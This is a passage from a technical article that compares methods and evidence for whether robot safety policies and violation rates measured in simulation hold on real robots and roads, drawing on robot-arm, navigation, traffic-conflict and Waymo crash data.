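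$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how cautious to be. Eight simulators were enough to keep policies within budget in three simulated tasks, and the extra training time was small.

The penalty applies mainly where the simulators disagree. When the task was to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart, disagreement grew with the force applied and peaked near the upright position, where a tiny difference determines which way the pole falls. Training with a lower budget is simpler, but it adds the same caution in states where the simulators are accurate. On the real race car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both lowered the real cost, but not enough, and with a budget of zero the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint.

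### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles. Its cost was its kinetic energy on contact, so a crash had a higher cost than a light touch, plus 1 for each step outside the permitted area. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 on any step when a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because extreme joint movements can make the legs hit each other and the robot fall.

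SPiDR kept both machines within the budget, which plain domain randomisation did not, with little loss in task performance. The car did better at its task with SPiDR, because the domain-randomised policies drove too fast and overshot the goal. The Go1 walked about equally well with both methods, and As and colleagues found the same difference in safety when they repeated the comparison with another training algorithm. With a rival method called RAMU, which trains in a single simulator with pessimistic estimates of future cost, the robot followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed all of its trials without a fall.

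The samples are small, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. They are enough to show that domain randomisation was far over budget, but not to rule out occasional disasters under SPiDR. A policy that fell in a quarter of its runs would still complete ten in a row without a fall about 6% of the time, and one that crashed in 40% of its runs would complete five in a row without a crash about 8% of the time.

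The results are also less of a blind prediction than they look. As and colleagues advise starting on the real machine with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the real cost comes close to the budget. On the car, they tried $\lambda$ values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, as well as no penalty, and report that with 45 the car met the constraint and still drove well. They argue, correctly, that the first deployment is safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, but choosing that value requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

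### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement between simulators reveals only the errors that the varied parameters affect. If an engineer varies friction and motor strength but gives every simulator the same script for pedestrians, the simulators will all predict the same next step for a pedestrian, however wrong the script is. On their conference poster, As and colleagues fairly describe disagreement as "a good heuristic".

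Their theorem about it has a term for the shared error. With high probability, the true mismatch is at most

$$C_1\,\upsilon(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n,$$

where the $C$s are constants and $\varepsilon$ limits how far reality and each simulator may lie from the simulators' combined prediction. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $\varepsilon$ alone. The theorem measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can do something that no simulator ever does. It also requires the simulators' predictions to be spread out by some minimum amount everywhere, which excludes the case where they all agree and are all wrong.

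In the example of the bold and cautious robot, all the simulators are identical, so $\upsilon$ picks up only the randomness of the outcome, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the cautious one. The penalty is therefore slightly larger for the cautious action, even though it is safer. Even so, with a multiplier of 3.6, only the cautious action stays within the budget. With a multiplier of 1.8, the best policy in simulation picks the bold action about half the time, and its real cost is about 5.9, over the budget of 5.4. The simulators provide no way to tell that 3.6 is the right multiplier.

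The penalty sometimes helps even when all the training simulators share an error. In another test with simulated race cars, every training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method in the comparison that met the constraint. This is likely because the training simulators disagreed most about fast, hard manoeuvres, where tyre forces also matter. A policy that avoided the disagreement would therefore also avoid the manoeuvres affected by the missing forces.

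The reverse can happen with errors in calm situations. Simulators with different friction and motor strength give almost identical predictions for a robot that is standing still. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reports that an agent under SPiDR may stop completely to avoid costs. Stopping only wastes time in an empty arena, but it could be the most dangerous thing a robot can do on a crosswalk with a bus approaching, and the penalty would encourage it.

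### Other bounds from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) proves that if a policy meets its budget under all dynamics within some distance of the training simulator, it also meets it in every environment in a target set. The distance must be large enough to include the target environment farthest from the simulator. Such a distance always exists, but computing it requires knowing the target environments.

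Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the probability of staying safe for a whole run, which is closer to what a passer-by cares about than an average cost. Their policy trains on a simplified drone that takes up any commanded tilt instantly. A real drone lags behind the command while a controller brings it round. If the policy stays safe on the simplified drone with probability at least $1-\delta$, then on the full one

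$$\Pr(\text{no violation})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{K(e_0+\beta R)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, $R$ is the total change in the commands over the run, $\beta$ is the error that each unit of change adds, and $K$ is the sensitivity of the drone's motion to tilt. With $\delta=0.025$, $K=0.5$, $e_0=0.02$, $\beta=0.1$ and $R=1$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 85.5% if the controller halves the error at each step ($\alpha=0.5$), but only 37.5% if 90% of the error remains after each step ($\alpha=0.9$).

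In Han and Feng's method, the policy uses $N$ real steps recorded after deployment to estimate which of the possible environments it is in. Its expected cost is at most $d+L_c\,\epsilon(N)$, where $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error of that estimate and $L_c$ is how sensitive the cost is to that error. The policy starts out cautious and becomes less so as the estimate improves.

| Bound | Main assumption about reality | Real data needed |
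|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Close to the simulators' combined prediction, with the same costs and starting states | None in the theorem, but trials to tune $\lambda$ in practice |
| Zubia and colleagues | Within the range of dynamics over which the policy stays safe | None, so the required range is unknown |
| Rabiei and colleagues | Identical to the simplified model except for the controller's lag | No recorded runs, but figures for how well the controller tracks commands |
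| Han and Feng | One of the environments that training could have drawn, in all of which the policy is safe | Recorded steps from deployment, with a tighter bound as they accumulate |

Only As and colleagues tested their method on physical machines. Rabiei and colleagues flew a simulated drone from 100 starting points for each controller setting and saw violations only with slow, poorly damped controllers. Zubia and colleagues added random noise to a policy's actions during training, then varied the simulated robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. One noise level cut the worst-case cost from 805 to 3 in their simplest arena, where the budget was 5, but raised it from 537 to 859 in their most cluttered arena. They warn that each figure comes from a single batch of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much noise is best.

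Han and Feng, who did not invent SPiDR, also tested it. They trained policies for a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost budget of 10, then ran them in simulated environments outside the training range. The average cost was 35.9 with domain randomisation, 11.2 with SPiDR and 8.9 with Han and Feng's own method. In a simulated driving task with a budget of 20, SPiDR's cost was 18.5. SPiDR's use of disagreement between simulators therefore removed most of the excess cost in both tasks, but did not guarantee staying within budget in either.

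In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy someone is about to deploy. They propose a test whose guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, but it needs recorded runs from a policy that already operates safely in the real world.

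## How simulated results have compared with real robots

Most of those bounds depend on figures that nobody can get without the real robot. The alternative is to run policies both in a simulator and on a real robot and compare the results. Roboticists usually compare task completion rates. A few have also compared safety violations, for which the agreement is less consistent.

### Two measures of agreement

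Suppose researchers test $n$ policies, and policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the robot. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

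The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores equals 1 when the plotted pairs lie on a rising straight line, even if the two scores in each pair differ, and is near 0 when there is no linear relation.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) looks only at pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|y_i-y_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big].$$

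The term in bold is 1 if the two policies rank differently in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real performance among the misranked pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies. The best possible score is 0.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose three delivery policies finish 90%, 80% and 20% of their trips on real streets, and a company tries two simulators:

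| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | SRCC | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real streets | 90% | 80% | 20% | | |
| Simulator X | 80% | 90% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.067 |
| Simulator Y | 95% | 30% | 25% | 0.66 | 0 |

Simulator X swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart in reality, so its MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.067. Simulator Y gets the order right but makes B look almost as bad as C. Y is the better simulator if the company only wants to pick the best policy, but X is better if it wants to know whether B is good enough to use.

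### Policies that slid along walls

In 2019 researchers competed to build the best navigation policy in the Habitat simulator, and Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether results from such a contest would hold on a real robot. They trained nine policies, arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Then they sent a small wheeled robot along the same routes in the lab and in the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

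With the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was 0.18. Nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, while success rates on the robot varied widely. Much of this mismatch came from sliding, the Habitat setting that also greatly changed the collision counts in VLN-SAFE. Policies had learned to push into an obstacle and glide around it, which gave them shortcuts through space the robot could not occupy. The real robot stops when its bump sensors detect contact. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and set the simulated motor noise to zero, the SRCC for success rose to 0.844.

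They picked those settings from 22 combinations for having the highest SRCC on these nine policies, so some of the rise may be luck that would not carry over to a tenth policy. But sliding has an obvious physical explanation, and most of the gain is probably real.

Neither figure measures safety. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal, and the researchers ended a run early only if it passed 40 collisions, so a robot could hit the boxes dozens of times and still succeed. The sliding is more worrying for safety than the correlation, because it means that policies had learned in the simulator to use contact with walls to get around.

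### Matching the simulator to the robot

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five networks that turn camera images into a compact summary for a robot's policy to act on. Across four tasks, such as pushing a cube and opening a drawer, the SRCC between results on an existing simulated benchmark and on real robots was −0.475. The researchers then built simulated versions of their own tasks, matching the camera positions and the number of training demonstrations. They also stopped picking the best-scoring version of each policy, because doing so on real robots would take too long. With these changes, the SRCC rose to 0.895.

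That correlation is high partly because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Each of the 20 data points is one network on one task. Reaching for a position succeeded about 90% of the time both in simulation and in reality, while pushing a cube scored below 50% in both. A simulator could produce a high correlation just by reproducing this difference between tasks. Subtracting each task's average from its scores leaves a correlation of about 0.66, which is closer to what an engineer choosing a network for one task should expect.

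The comparison also used different policies in simulation and on robots. Silwal and colleagues trained the first set on simulated demonstrations and the second on real ones. When they moved the simulation-trained policies onto the robots, most failed. The five that had picked up a bottle in 70% to 87% of simulated runs never picked one up on a real robot. The 0.895 therefore supports using the simulator to choose between networks, but it doesn't show that a policy tested in simulation will behave the same way on a robot.

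More recent simulators look much more like the places they copy. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a few minutes of video of a room into a simulated scene with realistic surfaces and solid objects. It also gives each policy a little extra training on simulated demonstrations so that the remaining visual differences don't impair its performance. Simulated and real performance had an average correlation of 0.9, and the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large benchmark that runs on real robots.

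*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a simulator's agreement with a real robot can depend on the test. The study compared five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm. When the researchers reworded the instructions, one of the simulators, VLA-Arena, ranked the five models in the same order as the real-arm tests, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

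The best of the three simulators, REALM, had an average rank correlation (the Pearson correlation between the policies' positions in the rankings) of 0.700. Training each model briefly on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised the correlation to 0.875 and lowered the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. With 20 demonstrations, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes to a scene hurt a model most, which the study attributes to overfitting to the simulated tasks. An engineer would need real-robot results to find out where the extra training stops helping.

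### Violations on a real robot arm

All of these figures measure task completion. Peng and colleagues, whose ManiGuard benchmark checks household tasks against written safety rules, also compared violations in simulation and on real robots. They tested three fine-tuned policies (π0.5, its predecessor π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6) on two tasks: picking an object out of crowded tableware, and opening a drawer without knocking over anything in its way. Each policy did each task in the original scene and in an altered one. In half of the altered runs the target object looked different, and in the other half the objects stood in different places. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene had 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones.

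The correlation across the twelve was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, which means finishing the task without breaking a rule. For the violation rate, it was 0.09. The counts behind the last two figures, out of 30 runs each, are:

| Task and scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Runs with a violation, simulated | Runs with a violation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
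| Tableware, original | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tableware, altered | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, original | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, altered | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

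In total, the policies completed the task in 131 of 360 simulated runs and 134 of 360 real ones. But they broke a rule in 46 simulated runs and 123 real ones.

The tableware task accounts for most of the difference. In simulation, no policy broke a rule on this task, either in these runs or in the main benchmark. On the real robot, there were 4 violations in 90 runs of the original scene and 53 in 90 runs of the altered scenes. π0.5 completed the altered task more often in reality than in simulation (27 times against 18), but it broke a rule in 14 of those 27 successes. Someone who checked only success would have concluded that the simulator slightly underestimated π0.5 on this task.

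With the drawer, the simulator did record violations, but how well its ranking matched the real one depended on the scene. In the original scene, GR00T had the most violations both in simulation and in reality. In the altered scenes, the simulated order was the reverse of the real one, with GR00T having the most simulated violations but the fewest real ones, and π0.5 the opposite. The MMRV for violation rates there is 0.44, which means the simulator placed a typical policy in the wrong order relative to another whose real rate differed by 44 percentage points.

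Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. The first claim seems too strong. It rests on safe success, which ranked the three policies in the same order in simulation and in reality in all four scenes, but a policy can score well on safe success mainly by being good at the task. In the altered drawer scenes, π0.5 had the most safe successes on the real robot, 5 out of 30, and also the most violations, 19 out of 30. GR00T did almost nothing useful in those scenes but broke a rule in only 4 runs, so someone choosing a policy for a kitchen full of glassware might reasonably prefer it.

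The study has weaknesses as a test of the simulator, and Peng and colleagues call it an initial one. They matched the physical scenes to the simulated ones only approximately, with one physical scene per task. ManiGuard's program scored the simulated runs, while a person scored the real runs by eye. If that person counted hard knocks that the program would not have counted, some of the extra violations come from the scoring rather than the physics. Scoring alone is less likely to explain why there were 4 violations in the original tableware scene and 53 in the altered ones, unless the person became much stricter between the two.

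Twelve data points also leave a wide margin of error. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.5 to 0.6 for the violation correlation and about 0.7 to 0.97 for the success correlation. They are not fully independent, because the same three policies appear four times each. Simulated and real violations could therefore still be moderately correlated, but probably not as strongly as simulated and real success.

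### Collisions on the ground

For robots that drive around, Silwal and colleagues published a small set of paired collision counts. They trained six policies in simulation to find the place shown in a photograph, then tested each in a real apartment and in a simulated copy of it:

| Policy's image network | Collisions per run, simulated | Collisions per run, real |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 11.2 | 3.0 |
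| R3M | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| CLIP | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| MVP | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| VC-1 Base | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| VC-1 Large | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The correlation between simulated and real collision counts is 0.92, about as high as the best correlations for success. Most of it comes from the policy without pre-training, which collided far more than the others both in simulation and on the real robot. Without that policy the correlation is 0.61, which with only five points is compatible with no relation at all. MVP had the fewest real collisions but the third-highest count in simulation. There were also 3 to 14 times as many collisions in simulation as in the real runs. Part of that gap may come from the rules of the test, because collisions ended some real runs early and so kept the real counts down. Each real figure also comes from only ten runs.

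*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports many more real trials, but with only one policy. The researchers trained it in simulation to drive a small robot between pillars, then tested it on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a lab with the same layout. In 500 real trials, the robot reached its goal 90.0% of the time, down from 98.3% in simulation. The overall safety rate was nearly the same, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in reality, and the researchers take this as a sign that the policy kept its safety margins.

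Over the same trials, the collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0% on real robots. The simulated rate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs, but the real rate represents 40 collisions in 500 trials.

The safety rate could stay level because it measures the share of moments that pass a calculated check, not the number of collisions. At each moment, software works out the range of speeds and turns the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly off. It then takes nine commands from that range and calculates whether any of them would bring the robot too close to an obstacle before its next decision. The calculation assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. He and colleagues partly attribute the real robot's lower success rate to delays in its response, which the check does not include.

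Averaging over moments also hides how many runs include a dangerous one. Judging by the computing times in the paper, a typical run has about 90 moments to check, so a safety rate of 99% could mean one dangerous moment in nearly every run. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91.0% of moments passed the safety check.

The simulated cost in this study, the number of steps a robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle, was a poor guide to collisions even in the simulator. A policy trained with a rival method had a lower average cost than the one He and colleagues deployed (1.17 against 1.52) but collided in more simulated runs (4.0% against 1.7%). The margins of error are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance. He and colleagues report real collision rates only for their own policy, so their results don't show which policy would have collided more often in the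 lab.

### Failures the simulator missed

Engineers can also use a simulator to find situations in which a single policy fails. To do this, they need to know how often a failure in simulation also happens on the real robot, and how often the real robot fails in a situation that the policy passed in simulation.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured both with a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. They searched for small patches of noise that, laid over the camera image, would upset the rover's steering. From 600 of these they chose 60 to try on the real rover, half of which had made the simulated rover leave its track. They ran each patch twice in simulation and once in reality, and compared each simulated run with the real one:

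| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real rover left the track in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated rover did, but also in 28 of the 59 where the simulated rover stayed on. A simulated failure was therefore a much more reliable predictor of the real result than a simulated pass. The simulator predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, or 67%.

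The 67% catch rate depends on how Sohail and colleagues picked their sample. Half of the patches they sampled had caused a failure in simulation, but in a typical batch from their search, 70% did. At the same error rates, the simulator would have caught about 82% of real failures in such a batch. If only 5% of test conditions had caused simulated failures, it would have caught about 10%, because nearly all the real failures would have been among the conditions that passed in simulation. That 10% is too low for ordinary driving conditions, which would presumably cause fewer real failures after a simulated pass than patches designed to confuse the camera, but a simulator's catch rate on hard cases still does not apply to everyday ones.

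The two tracks also had different shapes, a large oval with long straights in simulation and a tighter U with less room to recover in reality, so some of the 28 misses may come from the harder track rather than from errors in the simulated physics or images. The researchers chose different tracks to test whether the noise patches worked on more than one layout, but this makes the study less useful as a measure of the simulator.

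In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for dangerous behaviour in a simulator that uses a video-generating model instead of a physics engine. They retrained the model, Veo 2, on robot recordings so that it generates video of what happens next from the current camera images and the arm's planned movements. On ordinary tasks, the success rates of eight policies were lower in simulation than on real robots, but the simulated and real rates were strongly correlated.

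For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues used AI to edit hazards into pictures of a tabletop and ran a policy in the resulting scenes. When told to hurry and grab a red block, the simulated robot moved its gripper into a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. They then rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

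This is good evidence that the method finds real problems, and finding them in generated video is much safer than finding them on a real robot near someone's hand. But these examples don't show how often the simulation is right, because the paper does not report how many simulated hazards failed to recur in reality, or what happened in real versions of scenes where the simulated robot behaved well. Sohail and colleagues learned about their simulator's misses only because they also ran the patches that had seemed harmless. A similar check here would require staging real scenes with knives and hot pans in which nobody expects trouble.

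### Why success can agree when violations do not

Success and violations depend on different parts of the simulation. To pick up a cup, a policy has to recognise it, reach it and close the gripper around it. Small errors in friction or weight rarely change the outcome, and if the first grasp slips, the robot can often try again. A violation, however, can result from a single moment of contact.

A robot arm reaching for a cup may brush slowly against a glass, pushing it at height $h$ above the table. If the glass's base has radius $b$, the glass slides when its friction coefficient with the table is below $b/h$ and tips over when it is above. With $b=3$ cm and $h=10$ cm, the threshold is 0.3. In a simulator with friction set at 0.25, the glass slides a little and no rule is broken. On a real table with friction of 0.35, it tips over. The robot picks up the cup both times, so the success rates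 match even though only the real glass falls.

An error like this could explain why the simulated tableware never toppled, but so could the difference in scoring. Video models are also known to have trouble with contact. Choromanski and colleagues show a generated clip in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available video models they tried were unreliable at physical interactions, and they use a conventional physics engine instead.

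Rare violations also make agreement between simulated and real results hard to detect. Suppose one policy breaks a rule in 2% of runs and another in 4%, and each gets 30 runs. The worse policy will show more violations only about half the time. The two will tie about 31% of the time, and the better policy will look worse about 18% of the time. A correlation based on such counts would be weak even with a perfect simulator. Rare violations may be part of the problem with collision rates like the Jackal's, but they do not explain the robot arm results, where a third of the real runs had a violation.

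The bigger problem in ManiGuard's comparison was that the simulated scores differed too little. A correlation needs scores that vary, which is also why the SRCC was so low when almost every policy in Habitat succeeded almost every time. Six of ManiGuard's twelve simulated violation rates were zero, and the other six, from the drawer task, ranged from 13% to 40%. If those six had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the actual figure was just under 10. The simulated rates therefore contained hardly any information about which policy or scene was worse. The real drawer rates had a standard deviation of 27 points, about three times what chance would produce.

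Statisticians can correct a correlation for noise of this kind, but only if some of the variation reflects true differences. More simulated runs would show whether it does, and they require few resources. A thousand runs per combination would shrink the chance variation in the drawer task to about 1.4 points. More runs would not help with the tableware if the simulated glasses cannot fall over.

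## Whether violations and near misses predict injuries in driving

Even if a simulator predicted every real violation correctly, we still wouldn't know how many of those violations hurt somebody. Driving offers the best evidence on this, because police and insurers have recorded crashes for decades and traffic engineers have spent much of that time looking for earlier warning signs.

### Measuring a near miss

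Traffic engineers call a near miss a traffic conflict. It occurs when two road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding unless one changes speed or direction. Engineers mostly use two measures of how close the road users came.

Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present speed and direction. A car moving at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a stopped bus, has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. Engineers usually record the lowest value in each encounter, and 1.5 seconds is a common cut-off for a serious conflict. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a car reaches a spot 0.8 seconds after a cyclist has cleared it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

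The two measures can give conflicting results for the same encounter. A driver who brakes hard for a crossing cyclist and then waits has a short time-to-collision but a long post-encroachment time. Conversely, a driver who passes just behind the cyclist at a steady speed may have a very short post-encroachment time without ever having been on a collision course. Neither measure accounts for how hard the impact would have been, so being one second from contact at walking pace counts the same as being one second away at 50 km/h.

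A simulator can turn either measure into a safety rule, for example by adding a cost whenever time-to-collision drops below 1.5 seconds. Every serious conflict then counts as a violation. The question is whether places or policies with more violations also have more injuries.

### Near misses against crash records

The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 summary, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, describes software that finds conflicts, or near misses, in simulated traffic. Researchers simulated 83 urban four-way junctions with traffic lights and compared the conflicts at each with its crash history, taken from insurance claims. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions. A model based on average daily traffic did better, accounting for 68%. The comparison slightly favors the traffic model, because the simulation covered only the morning peak while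 the traffic counts covered the whole day.

There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every real crash, and the ratio varied with the type of conflict. Rear-end and lane-change conflicts correlated with crashes. Conflicts between crossing paths, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, did not, because the simulated drivers produced too few of them. When the researchers compared 11 pairs of road designs, one design often had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues report in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* that results from other users of the software have also been inconsistent. They point out that most traffic simulators were built to study flow and lack parts essential for studying safety.

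Studying near misses on real roads avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated drivers. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* found a significant relationship between crash counts and the number of short post-encroachment times in video footage. The researchers measured those times by hand, frame by frame, because neither of the automatic systems they tried was accurate enough.

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard-braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in all, on some 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. In both states, stretches with more hard braking had significantly more crashes after adjusting for traffic volume, road type, ramps and lanes. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California.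 If this is the natural logarithm, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk, but this description fits Virginia much better than California. With so many stretches of road in the data, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. They suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits explain the difference between the states. An engineer who measured the relationship in one state and applied it in the other would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

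The study also compares places, whereas a company choosing a driving policy needs to compare policies on the same streets. A merge where everyone brakes hard is probably dangerous. But a policy that brakes hard more often than another may be following too closely, or it may be reacting to hazards that the other policy drives into.

### Extrapolating from near misses to contact

Correlating near misses with crashes requires crash records, which are incomplete. The ratio between the two may also be unstable, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes. Some traffic researchers therefore use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate floods higher than any on record. They measure how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to contact, then extend that pattern to estimate how often collisions happen. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation* proposed this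 method for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights, using eight-hour recordings of traffic.

The first step is to put a minus sign in front of each encounter's lowest time-to-collision, so that larger numbers are more dangerous and contact is at zero. The engineer then picks a threshold $u$ and keeps only the encounters beyond it. For a high enough threshold, theory says that the amounts by which they exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale $\sigma$, which sets how spread out the near misses are, and a shape $\xi$, which sets how fast the tail dies away. If a fraction $\zeta$ of encounters pass the threshold, then

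$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Suppose the threshold is −1.5 seconds, one encounter in a hundred passes it, and the scale is 0.3. The fraction in the formula is then 1.5/0.3 = 5, and the answer depends on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Value in brackets | Chance that a near miss ends in contact | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 to the power 10, or 0.00098 | about 1 in 100,000 encounters |
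| −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 to the power 6.67, or 0.000097 | about 1 in a million encounters |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 | none |

When the shape is negative, near misses never exceed $u-\sigma/\xi$. With a shape of −0.20, that limit is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so vehicles come arbitrarily close to contact but never touch.

The data rarely determine the shape that precisely. The standard error of the estimate is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ near misses. With 100 near misses and an estimate of −0.15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.02. If the scale stays at 0.3, the crash rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 12,000. Narrowing the interval to −0.20 to −0.10 would take over 1,100 near misses, and the table shows how much uncertainty would still remain.

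In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested the method on simulated near misses. They ran five one-hour simulations of each of five junctions in Leeds, first with drivers that followed fixed rules and then with drivers controlled by a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They compared the forecasts with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023.

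With rule-following drivers, every forecast was either zero or statistically invalid. Earlier studies had succeeded with such drivers, but only after tuning them to recordings from the same junctions. With the neural network, the average forecast from the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions. The network's own crashes were useless for predicting real ones. At one junction its cars crashed 27 times in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year, while the real junction had fewer than three a year. The researchers attribute this to training data that contained plenty of near misses but few or no crashes. A simulator's near misses may therefore be more informative than its collisions, at least when it has been trained on real traffic that shows how people get into and out of danger.

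The five successes are weaker evidence than they sound. The junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the confidence intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also fall within all five intervals, and a guess of one crash a year has a smaller average error than the method does. The forecasts were also unstable. When Liu, Prato and Markkula pooled the near misses from all five runs before fitting the tail, the forecast for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, and two of the five forecasts fell outside their intervals. As printed, their formula leaves out the number of near misses per hour, so a junction with ten times as many near misses would get the same forecast if they had the same distribution.

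Even a perfect version of this method would predict only crashes, so predicting injuries would require further data on how hard the vehicles hit and whom they hit.

### Waymo in simulation and in service

In 2021, researchers at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo (2023) cited this work, along with real-world results from its first million driverless miles, as evidence that it could reduce injuries and deaths.

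By the end of June 2026 the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these crash rates beside a human benchmark:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
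| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

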